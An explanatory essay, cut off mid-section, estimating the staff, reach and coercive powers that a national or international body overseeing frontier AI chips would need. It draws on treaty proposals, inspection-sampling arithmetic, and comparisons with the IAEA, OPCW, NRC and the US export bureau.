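# How large and how powerful an oversight body for frontier AI compute would need to be

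## What a compute oversight body does and how its size and power are measured

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power, or compute, that AI systems need. Developers build the most capable systems on many thousands of specialised chips, so a government that knows where those chips are and how they are used gains some influence over who builds such systems, and how. An oversight body is any national or international institution that monitors AI compute and enforces rules on it. Proposals range from a national regulator to a worldwide treaty organisation, and their supporters and critics disagree sharply about how many staff such a body would need and how much power over other people. The disagreement is partly real and partly due to people using "size" to mean four different things.

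### Chips as a handle on AI

Building an AI system takes data, algorithms and compute. Once data or algorithms are published, anyone can copy them at almost no cost and nobody can recall them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons why compute, which depends on physical chips, is easier to govern. Large clusters are hard to hide because they fill big buildings and draw a lot of power. A chip's holder can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Officials can count chips and measure their speed, and very few companies can make them.

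The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, count three producers of the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers worldwide, according to Belfield (2024) in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, while each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59.

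Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) hold over 70% of the world's AI compute, with Google alone holding about a quarter. Chinese firms held just over 5% at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, so inspecting an OpenAI training run would probably mean visiting a building that another company owns. The world's stock of AI compute tripled during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

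A body that governs through chips is much better placed to stop a frontier model from being built than to control it afterwards. Training builds a model by running an enormous number of calculations over data, which ties up thousands of chips for months in the case of a frontier model. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers or actions, and a single copy needs far fewer chips. Sastry and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to detect which computers are running a stolen or published model. They also concede that some narrow but dangerous models need little compute in the first place.

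### Measuring compute

Two recent proposals work out chip control in unusual detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Under this MIRI agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban large training runs, restrict AI research and monitor every sizeable group of AI chips.

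Plan A is the recommendation in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's summary in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them into data centres that each side's auditors can inspect.

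The basic unit for both schemes is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. By Belfield's figure, OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, ten thousand times as many as GPT-2. Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, which the MIRI agreement sets at 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which a rule applies, such as a duty to report, a licence requirement or a ban.

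The MIRI agreement forbids new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute, and requires prior approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The chip limit is meant to help enforce the training limits, because inspectors can count chips but cannot observe a training run that has already finished.

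Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take them two years, and longer in practice, since no cluster runs at full speed all the time. The treaty also caps further training of an existing model at 10²³ FLOP, which sixteen chips could reach in 73 days. They could reach 10²² FLOP, where the duty to report begins, in about a week. An owner just under the limit could therefore hardly break the main ban but could fairly easily evade the lesser rules. To enforce those rules, the body would have to lower the limit and oversee many more owners.

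### Five jobs and who could do them

Control of compute comes down to five jobs:

1. Know where the chips are, by recording each one as it leaves the factory and following it to a data centre.
2. Check what the chips are doing, above all whether they are training a new model or running an old one.
3. Approve or refuse particular uses before they begin.
4. Find the chips that nobody declared.
5. Stop violations, by anything from a warning letter to cutting the power.

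Koopmanschap and Barten divide much the same work into three tasks: preventing misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips inside the system, and finding hidden ones. They reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and found that the proposals dealt mostly with chips already being monitored. Staffing estimates based on those proposals are likely to give too little weight to the other two tasks.

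No single institution has to do all five. A national ministry or regulator is the obvious candidate for registration, checks and approvals at home, and Belfield sketches how one might grow into a licensing agency. Companies would first notify the government of a planned training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for permission, as people who launch rockets or run certain high-risk biological experiments already do. An international inspectorate could sit above the national regulators. Belfield models it on the International Atomic Energy Agency and proposes that only countries with a certified national regime may import advanced chips, so exclusion from the chip market would provide much of the enforcement.

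Rival states could also check each other, and both detailed proposals favour this approach. Under the MIRI agreement, a run between the two training thresholds could not start until American and Chinese inspectors were both physically present and had each approved it in writing. Plan A would create no global regulator. According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of the position of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, each country would regulate its own companies and could verify what the others were doing. Under the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, technology companies would still own and operate the data centres where training happens, with auditors and monitoring devices from both governments inside.

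Arrangements like these make it hard to decide who counts as part of the body. The MIRI agreement has a central organ, the Coalition Technical Body, with divisions for chip tracking, chip-use verification and research controls, but member states' intelligence agencies and police forces would search for existing chips. Counting only the Technical Body's payroll would therefore understate the number of people doing oversight work.

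### Size, reach, coercive capacity and discretion

An oversight body's size is its staff and budget. Its reach is the number and kind of people, firms and premises it may monitor. Its coercive capacity is what it can make others do against their will, such as let inspectors in, hand over data, pay a fine or shut down. Its discretion is how much its officials may decide without being constrained by a fixed rule, a court or a superior.

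An oversight body's size and reach can change separately, as one clause of the MIRI agreement illustrates. Where delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General of the Technical Body may immediately change the training thresholds, the cluster limit or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto, approves it. If the Director-General cut the cluster limit from 16 H100-equivalents to 7, every owner of a single eight-chip H100 server would come under the treaty that day. The body's reach would grow by the Director-General's decision alone, but its size would not change until it hired more inspectors.

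*The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) distinguishes despotic from infrastructural power. Despotic power is the range of actions a state elite can take without routine, institutionalised negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the capacity to penetrate society and carry out decisions across the territory. Mann illustrates despotic power with the Red Queen, who can have anyone beheaded if they are at hand but has trouble reaching people who are out of sight. A modern tax office, which can take its share of everyone's income at source, is closer to infrastructural power. Roman emperors had a great deal of despotic power but little infrastructural power, capitalist democracies have the reverse, and Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union tended towards having both.

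Size and reach are mostly infrastructural power, while discretion is close to despotic power. Coercive capacity could be either. For example, a fine is ordinary administration if the firm can appeal it, but closer to despotic power if it can't.

Mann treats the two kinds of power as independent in principle but probably linked in practice. A state that can get more done makes more binding rules, and it becomes more likely to treat individuals and marginal groups despotically. On his account, capitalist democracies are strong against individuals and weak against dominant groups. A compute regulator's main targets would be some of the richest companies in the world, so it could easily turn out timid with Google and heavy-handed with a university laboratory. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018), an article in *Theory and Society* on the American case, warns that infrastructural power can be used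 for despotic ends, especially in war. A body that governments set up during a security emergency would start out in conditions close to war.

An oversight body can rank high on some of the four quantities and low on others. For example, an agency of five thousand people could register every AI chip, visit every data centre by appointment and publish what it finds, but have no power to enter without consent, fine anyone or refuse a training run. The agency would be large and have wide reach, but any firm could ignore it.

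An oversight body's staff numbers can fail to show how much power it has. If a dozen officials could halt every registered chip, they would hold power over everyone whose work depends on those chips. Plan A comes close to this. Its rules, as Alexander lists them in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, include cryptographic software that would eventually let either the United States or China stop the chips in data centres at any time. How alarming such power is depends on the officials' discretion. If they may act only on a court order, or only when the holders of other keys agree, they are functionaries. If they may act on their own judgement, they hold arbitrary power that they can use from a distance.

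The dozen people who operate the switch still depend on the five thousand, or on company employees who do the same work under orders. The switch works only on chips that somebody has already found, registered and fitted with the software, so it has no effect on a hidden cluster. The size of the office that operates it is therefore a poor measure of how much labour the whole system takes.

The public argument over chip control tends to treat the four as one. Critics of Plan A have called it a "global panopticon" and fear that lasting control needs a worldwide police state, a fear that some advocates of control partly share. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. On this trend, they argue, only a draconian regime could last more than a few years, since ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.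 They offer this as a reason for restricting research as well as chips. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that registering chip factories and inspecting data centres resembles the way the United States already licenses the makers and sellers of controlled drugs. The two sides are partly describing different periods. Licensing is a fair description of the reach a body would need now, if Kokotajlo is right that about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that their owners could declare. The police-state argument concerns the reach it would need once a dangerous cluster fits in a spare room. Alexander partly concedes this in the Astral Codex Ten post on Plan A, where he accepts that stopping progress in chips and algorithms entirely could take authoritarian-seeming measures. He gives this as one reason for a deal that finishes its work within a few decades.

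## Watching declared chips: the tasks and the staff they take

As long as a dangerous cluster fills a large building, most of an oversight body's routine work is tracking chips that their owners have already reported. Very few factories make the chips, so recording new ones is fairly easy. Many more buildings house them afterwards, and the number of inspectors the body needs depends largely on how many of those buildings there are.

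### From the factory to the data centre

An AI chip starts as a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. A packaging plant joins the die to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Once the chip is tested, a manufacturer builds it into a server, often with seven others. The server goes, sometimes through a distributor, to a buyer who installs it in a data centre. Under the MIRI agreement, the Coalition Technical Body would coordinate monitoring of each of these steps, including memory production. Any factory the body could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips until monitoring was possible.

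There are few checkpoints because a few companies dominate this supply chain (TSMC for logic dies, ASML for lithography machines, and three firms for memory). Scher and colleagues add that most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) counts fewer than 20 plants that make cutting-edge AI chips, and Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* puts the number at under two dozen.

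Monitoring several points on the supply chain also lets inspectors check one company's figures against another's. AI chips use a large amount of high-bandwidth memory, which sets them apart from phone chips made in the same factory. If the memory makers shipped enough for a million chips and the packaging plants reported only 900,000, somebody would have to account for the memory for the other 100,000. Tracking lithography machines could give earlier warning of a secret factory for the most advanced chips, since it would need them before it could make anything.

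The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent for posting inspectors at factory gates. It allowed inspections of former missile plants for thirteen years, and inspectors could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any departing vehicle big enough to carry a missile. Chips are harder to monitor because one fits in a briefcase and its capabilities are difficult to judge from the outside. Inspectors at a chip plant would probably need production records and test results as well as a post at the gate.

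Once a chip leaves the factory, the main tool is a register of who owns it and where it is. Scher and Thiergart rate such a register as highly feasible and think governments could set one up in under a year. *OHGOOD*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, outlines an organisation to run such a register, the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database. The register matters because a lost chip is hard to recover. Scher and Thiergart note that chips look like any other computer equipment from a distance, and they would rather track them continuously from the factory than search for secret data centres later.

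Under the MIRI agreement, a chip's owner would have to give the Technical Body 14 days' notice of any transfer, at home or abroad, and wait for permission. Inspectors could watch the move. The body would normally approve sales among member states and refuse sales to anyone outside. It would keep counting broken chips until it had certified their destruction, so that an owner could not report a working chip as broken and secretly sell it. A milder US export rule, issued in January 2025 by BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, required certain accredited companies to give 60 days' notice before moving chips from one country to another. The government later rescinded it.

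Plan A has a similar chain of checks. According to Astral Codex Ten, chip factories, data centres and the companies that buy chips would all have to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need the government's permission to resell. Auditors in the factories would make sure that new chips went only to licensed buyers.

Part of this already exists in the United States. In January 2026, as part of a policy of allowing sales of certain chips to China, the Trump administration required chipmakers to identify their customers as a bank would and to certify the physical security of their customers' customers. Chipmakers must also send chips to an outside laboratory that confirms their performance. Companies pay their own compliance staff to do much of this work, so a headcount of the oversight body would leave out people the system needs.

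### Inside a declared site

Under the MIRI agreement, member states would have 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, move it into a declared site and give the Technical Body a register of the chips. The register would list the chips' locations, types and serial numbers and how they are connected, and states would update it at least every 90 days.

The 120 days look optimistic even by the timetable that Scher and colleagues give in their appendix on locating chips. Clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents come under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but clusters between 16 and 100 are allowed two years. They assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few very large clusters hold most of the chips. An oversight body could therefore be monitoring most AI compute quite early, before it had registered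 most of the clusters.

To keep the number of sites manageable, the treaty would make owners consolidate their chips. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could mostly stay where they are, with monitoring equipment added, while clusters under 1,000 would move into larger facilities. Owners would keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers do now. Sites would have to be practical for inspectors to reach, for instance no more than 12 hours from an airport with international flights. If there were still too many sites, the Technical Body could demand further consolidation.

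Inspectors would then have continuing access to the chips. The treaty's list of methods includes people on site, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Owners would also declare what their chips were running, and inspectors could check a declaration by running the same job again. If the Technical Body were still unsure, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would still have to spend time verifying that they stayed off.

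Plan A would combine inspection with public disclosure at its licensed data centres, or "whitesites". Any site that trains models would publish basic facts, such as the size of its training runs, in a public database, and someone would have to be able to prove that the site runs the code its owner says it does. A public database is cheap and lets rivals, journalists and academics look for contradictions, but a cheating owner will leave out the run that matters. The proof has to come from monitoring technology, which Astral Codex Ten says would take one or two years to get ready. Without it, Plan A would probably need about as many people on site as the MIRI agreement.

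Belfield would start more modestly, with trial inspections of only the largest clusters, designed to protect trade secrets. He treats routine on-site inspection as a long-term goal, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took thirteen years from its founding to agree its own model inspection rules.

### How many sites to visit

An oversight body that visits only some of its sites can still learn a good deal about the rest, provided that it picks them at random and nobody can predict the choice. Suppose there are N declared sites, D of them are breaking the rules, and inspectors visit n. They want the chance of missing every violator to be no more than b. The number of visits they need is approximately

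n = (1 − b^(1/D)) × (N − (D − 1)/2)

The formula comes from taking the violators one at a time. The chance that a given violator escapes a visit is 1 − n/N. If it escapes, all n visits fell among the other N − 1 sites, so the next violator escapes with the slightly lower probability 1 − n/(N − 1), and so on down to 1 − n/(N − D + 1). Multiplying these D terms gives the chance that everyone escapes. Because the terms are nearly equal, replacing their denominators with the average, N − (D − 1)/2, changes the product only slightly. The product is then a single term raised to the power D, and setting it equal to b and solving for n gives the formula.

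If ten of 1,000 sites are cheating, inspectors need about 258 visits to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of them (b = 0.05). Each violator then has roughly a 74% chance of escaping, but the chance that all ten escape is only about 5%. Inspectors would need 57 visits if fifty sites were cheating and 950 if only one were.

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), a paper on drawing audit samples, shows the same pattern for audits in general. An audit of 10% of items catches at least one of fifty bad items more than 99% of the time, but it catches a lone bad item only 10% of the time. The total number of items hardly matters unless the bad ones make up a sizeable share of them. By the same reasoning, if 1% of data centres were cheating, inspectors would need about 258 visits for 1,000 sites and only about 297 for 30,000.

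The IAEA reasons in much the same way. According to Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, it plans its samples around the probability of finding at least one defective item when the defects add up to a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. It can tolerate some risk of missing smaller discrepancies because a few grams of plutonium are too little to make a bomb.

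An oversight body for compute would have to choose its own significant quantity, the number of missing chips its inspections should be able to detect, and that choice would largely determine its workload. At a site that has declared 100,000 H100s, inspectors who picked serial numbers at random from the register would need to look for about 300 chips to have a 95% chance of noticing that 1,000 were missing. They would need to look for about 16,000 to have the same chance of noticing that 17 were missing, which is just enough to exceed the MIRI limit. The larger loss is also far more dangerous. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 1,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty's upper limit, in under twelve days, while 17 would need nearly two years.

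Splitting a theft across sites would not help a thief much to get round the smaller sample. If 1,000 or so chips went missing in batches of 17 from sixty such sites, inspectors who looked for 300 chips at every site would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one chip missing. However, they would have to treat a single missing chip as a warning, and any register of millions of chips will contain clerical errors, so following up false alarms could easily take longer than the sampling.

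*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applies the same logic to what chips have been doing. Inspectors would sample chips and look for stored snapshots of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, as evidence of a forbidden run. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 11,700 days of work by a single H100, or the same total split among many chips. If the owner finished within a month, the run would occupy about 390 chips, and inspectors at a site with 100,000 would need to sample about 760 for a 95% chance of finding one of them. Spreading the run over a year would cut the number to 32 chips at a time, but twelve monthly samples of roughly the same size would give about the same chance of catching it. If only half of the chips involved held a usable snapshot, the sample would have to double. The method also needs records that the owner cannot fake, which today's chips may not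 provide.

Sampling works in these cases because a large violation leaves many traces. It helps much less if a single site could do the damage. When D is 1, the formula reduces to n = (1 − b) × N, so the chance of catching a lone violator is the share of sites inspectors visit. NAPPO, the North American plant-protection organisation, likewise tells inspectors of plant shipments that a sample can show that infestation is below a certain level but can never prove that a pest is absent.

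Most regulators can accept missing some violations. A tax office does not expect to catch every false return, and it relies on penalties to keep the number down. Scher and colleagues cannot accept this for their treaty because they think one successful attempt by anyone to build superintelligence could be as bad as a nuclear war or worse. If the rule must never be broken, inspectors have to plan for D = 1 and visit nearly every site.

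Repeating a small sample each year would catch violators too slowly. With 258 random visits a year, inspectors would have about a 95% chance of catching a lone, persistent violator within ten years, but a site with 1,000 H100s could complete its forbidden run in less than two weeks. Inspectors might also miss violations at the sites they visit. If they recognised a violation 80% of the time, one visit to each of the 1,000 sites would leave a lone violator a 20% chance of escape, and a second full round would be needed to bring that below 5%. These figures exclude hidden capacity, because inspectors would choose sites only from the register.

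### From visits to staff

To turn visits into people, multiply the number of visits by the size of the team and the days that each visit takes, then divide by the number of days a year that an inspector can spend in the field:

inspectors = visits × team size × days per visit ÷ field days per inspector

Suppose a team has four people, a visit takes five days including travel, and an inspector spends 150 days a year in the field and the rest on reports, training and preparation. Then 1,000 visits a year would need about 133 inspectors, and 30,000 would need 4,000. These assumptions are illustrative, since nobody has yet run such an inspectorate for AI chips.

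Staffing one permanent post day and night takes about five people. A week has 168 hours and an employee works about 40, which gives about 4.2 people per post before allowing for holidays, sickness and training. One post at each of 1,000 sites would take about 5,000 people. The table gives the number of inspectors for several levels of coverage on the same assumptions.

| Coverage | 1,000 sites | 30,000 sites |
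|---|---|---|
| Random visits with a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten violators | 34 | 1,035 |
| Every site once a year | 133 | 4,000 |
| Every site once a month | 1,600 | 48,000 |
| One post at every site, day and night | 5,000 | 150,000 |

Team size, length of visit and field days make a fairly modest difference. A team of two would halve the staff needed for visits, while inspectors who managed only 100 field days would raise it by half. Permanent presence matters most, since replacing an annual visit with a post staffed around the clock all year multiplies the staff by almost 38. The number of sites comes next, with a factor of 30 between the two columns. Whether chip inspection needs a few hundred people or a hundred thousand therefore depends mostly on how many sites there are and whether they need a permanent presence.

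A reasonable working figure for the number of large sites is 1,000. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset of 775 data centres outside the United States. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of tens of thousands of data centres of every kind worldwide, of which only a small fraction are likely to house AI chips. The number of sites would rise steeply if owners of small clusters could keep them on their own premises.

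*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is optimistic for this reason. It reports 2,900 IAEA field inspections in 2019 and 2020, presumes that far fewer data centres hold cutting-edge AI chips, and suggests that governments could keep the number down by limiting how many sites they authorise. On the assumptions above, 2,900 visits would take about 390 inspectors. But this comparison works only if a few visits a year to each site are enough. The MIRI agreement's continuing access is much closer to the bottom row of the table, at least until cameras and other devices can replace people.

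A body could also watch some sites more closely than others, as the MIRI agreement allows. Permanent posts at the 100 largest sites and an annual visit to the other 900 would take 620 inspectors, about an eighth of the number needed for permanent posts at all 1,000. This makes sense if the largest sites hold most of the chips. But violators can also see which sites are lightly watched, and would have reason to cheat there. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together over a network, and that covert attempts under a ban on large runs would probably take this form.

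If the United States and China each insisted on their own inspector at every post, the staff would double from 5,000 to 10,000. Factories would add fewer people. Even twenty chip plants with ten permanent posts each would need only about 1,000, though memory, packaging and assembly plants would need some too. These figures exclude the analysts, interpreters, lawyers and technicians who support inspectors in the field.

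The body would also need more staff at the start than in routine operation. Scher and colleagues want personnel at the major data centres on the first day, to stop owners from smuggling chips out before the count. If there were 200 such sites, sending a team of four to each would take 800 inspectors, six times as many as visiting 1,000 sites once a year. The body could hardly recruit and train that many in time, so it would have to borrow them from national governments.

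Reducing the number of sites would keep the inspectorate small. Moving 30,000 scattered clusters into 1,000 buildings would cut the staff needed for permanent posts from 150,000 to 5,000, but thousands of firms and universities would have to give up physical possession of machines they own. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could force them to by eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation. The state would therefore need more coercive power than it would if the chips stayed where they were.

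## How large existing inspectorates are

Several existing agencies provide a check on whether the staffing formula's assumptions are realistic. The safeguards department of the IAEA verifies that governments do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants under the treaty that bans chemical weapons. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors and posts inspectors at them. BIS tries to keep advanced chips away from forbidden buyers. Three newer bodies examine frontier AI models: the European Union's AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

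The IAEA (2020) gives a full breakdown of its safeguards staff for 2018. It made just over 3,000 checks at just over 1,300 places in both 2018 and 2024, so its workload, measured in visits, has hardly grown. The IAEA and OPCW budget figures come from the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) and the budget that the OPCW (2025) adopted in November 2025. The remaining figures are rounded, and some are a year or two old.

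| Body | Staff | Yearly budget | What it covers | Staff per site | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | 918 with contractors, about 275 of them inspectors (2018) | €171.4 million (2026) | Over 1,300 sites in 190 states | 0.7 | Enters sites under agreements with states; reports breaches; cannot force entry |
| OPCW | About 500 | €82.9 million (2026) | Roughly 5,000 industrial plants open to inspection | 0.1 | Enters declared plants; member states decide on sanctions |
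| NRC | About 2,800 (2024) | About $940 million (2024) | 54 power plants, plus other licensees | 52 | Licenses, fines, orders shutdowns |
| BIS | Under 600 (2024) | $191 million (2024), $235 million (2026) | Controlled exports worldwide | No fixed list of sites | Refuses licences, blacklists, fines, arrests |
| EU AI Office | Over 125 (2025) | Part of the European Commission's budget | Developers of general-purpose models | None inspected routinely | Demands documents, tests models; the Commission can fine |
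| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff (2025) | £66 million | Models that developers share | None inspected routinely | None over developers |
| CAISI | A few dozen (2025) | About $10 million | Models that developers share | None inspected routinely | None over developers |

### What the ratios imply for data centres

IAEA inspectors spent 13,612 days in the field in 2018 on 3,011 visits. If these are inspector-days, a visit took about 4.5 of them and each inspector spent only about 50 days a year in the field. The earlier illustration assumed 20 inspector-days per visit and 150 field days a year. Both assumptions were too high, but their effects on the number of inspectors needed largely cancel. At the IAEA's rates, 1,000 visits a year would need about 91 inspectors, compared with 133 in the illustration.

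The department employs more than two other people for every inspector, including analysts, technicians and laboratory staff. At that ratio, the 91 inspectors would be part of an organisation of about 300 people. The department's number of inspectors is uncertain, but heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* puts it at 350. Nuclear Engineering International reports over 14,000 field days for 2023, which would be about 40 days for each of 350 inspectors. Planning for 40 to 50 field days per inspector would be prudent.

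An inspectorate with the IAEA's ratio of 0.7 staff per site would need about 700 people to cover 1,000 data centres. At the IAEA's 2018 spending per head, including voluntary contributions, it would cost about €120 million a year, roughly the price of 4,000 H100s.

That cost estimate is probably too low. Some of the 1,300 places under IAEA safeguards are hospitals and similar users holding small amounts of material, and national authorities do the first round of accounting. In 2018 the agency's safeguards covered nearly 213,000 "significant quantities", each about enough for a bomb, or more than 770 per inspector. Such a small staff can manage this because governments and plant owners pay for guarding the material.

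The OPCW's ratio is lower still, with 210 industry inspections planned for 2026, or about one plant in 24. If it chose plants at random, it would have about a 4% chance of visiting a lone violator that year and about a 35% chance of visiting at least one of ten. It weights its choices towards riskier plants, which helps. That much coverage may deter a company with a licence and a reputation to lose, but it would be far too little for the MIRI agreement.

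Once an inspectorate exists, expanding its coverage might not cost much. The OPCW's approved inspections rise from 210 in 2026 to 241 in 2027, and its verification budget rises by about €963,000. If nothing else in that budget changed, each extra inspection would cost about €31,000, a fifth of the average cost per inspection.

The NRC has about 52 staff per power plant, though many of them work on licence applications, safety research, fuel factories and medical uses of radiation. The more useful number for chip oversight is how many resident inspectors it assigns to each plant, which is at least two. Plant owners must give residents office space and the same immediate access that employees have. Residents move on after seven years at most, to keep them from growing too close to the people they inspect.

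Two residents at each of 1,000 data centres would make 2,000 inspectors, well short of the 5,000 needed to staff one post at each site day and night. Residents would mostly work ordinary hours, and whether that is enough depends on the size of the site. A thousand H100s need nearly twelve days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a resident would have at least eight working days to notice the run. A hundred thousand H100s could reach it in under three hours, possibly all outside working hours. Residents would therefore suit mid-sized sites, but the largest would still need constant monitoring by people or devices.

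Belfield expects that regulators of frontier AI models can concentrate on five to ten very large companies. The UK institute's hundred-odd technical staff would be at least ten per company, a high ratio by the standards of the nuclear and chemical inspectorates. But none of the three AI bodies counts chips or routinely visits data centres. The EU's law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and it relies on developers to report when they exceed that threshold. From August 2026 it lets the Commission demand information and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The British and American bodies test models with the developers' consent.

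### Money and access

Governments have kept both international inspectorates short of money. The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is frozen in cash terms, although under the agency's formula it should have risen by 3.8% to cover rising prices. The agency's verification programme has no assured funding for another €40.2 million of running costs, nearly a fifth of what it wants to spend. The regular budget pays for inspections, while improvements in equipment and methods depend increasingly on voluntary contributions, according to the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026). The strain extends to travel. In *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*, Di Sario (2026) quotes the Director General's chief of cabinet complaining that inspectors must fly ten hours in economy class before inspecting a nuclear facility.

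The OPCW's 210 inspections are a cut from its usual 241. India's delegation objected that the OPCW could have kept to 241 within a frozen budget. Thirty-two member states were behind with their dues when the OPCW passed its budget.

Fees would be a more reliable source of funding. The NRC recovers most of its costs from the companies it licenses. If chipmakers sold a million H100s a year, a fee of about $140 per chip, less than half a percent of the price, would fund the €120 million inspectorate. The body would then depend on the industry's sales, which is a problem, though a smaller one than depending on the goodwill of 190 governments.

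A larger budget does not get inspectors into a country whose government refuses them access. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, after Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites, and the inspectors had to leave. In February 2026, Iran told the agency that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026). The IAEA can report such a refusal but has no force of its own to overcome it.

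In 2024, 137 states had accepted both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material. An inspectorate for chips would presumably also take years to reach confident conclusions about a whole country.

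An oversight body for frontier AI compute would also take time to set up, and AI could change a great deal if the process took as long as it did for the IAEA. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, count seven years from the first American proposals for international control of nuclear material in 1946 to President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. Negotiating the IAEA's statute took three more years and bringing it into force took another, for a total of eleven.

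### Chip smuggling and the export bureau

BIS already tries to control where AI chips go, with fewer than 600 people who also handle every other export on its control list. Its main tool abroad is the end-use check, in which an officer visits a buyer to see whether the goods are where they were declared to be. BIS makes more than a thousand such checks a year across all controlled goods. In China, officers need the commerce ministry's cooperation. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia, although many smuggled chips pass through that region.

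The same think tank estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all H100s, they would be worth about $4.4 billion at 2025 prices, some 23 times the bureau's budget that year. Running in one place, they could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in about two hours. Smugglers could split them into 8,750 clusters of 16, just within the MIRI agreement's limit.

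The range is wide because no register exists from which anyone could count the missing chips. Other evidence at least confirms that the trade is large. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 chips and their successor, the H200, and had replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented company.

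It is hard to say how much of this is due to the bureau's size. One officer cannot inspect the data centres of a dozen countries, but a hundred officers without a chip register would still have to start from invoices written by smugglers. Smugglers could also set up a new company faster than officials could blacklist the old one. More staff and a chip register would each make the other more effective, and the smuggling figures come from a system that has had too little of both.

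Congress has since raised the bureau's budget by 23%, from $191 million to $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, though the administration had asked for about $300 million. At the bureau's spending per employee, the extra $44 million would pay for perhaps 140 more people. The January 2026 policy of allowing some chip sales to China should reduce the incentive to smuggle the permitted chips, but demand for the forbidden ones will remain.

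### Licensing medicines and policing drugs

In July 2026 Scott Alexander used a different agency to argue in Astral Codex Ten that chip control need not be oppressive. He wrote that a regulation can do harm by making the regulated thing more expensive or unavailable, or through enforcement that spreads into the rest of life. The American ban on cocaine did the second kind of harm on a large scale, with no-knock raids, stop-and-frisk searches, sniffer dogs at airports and rich cartels abroad.

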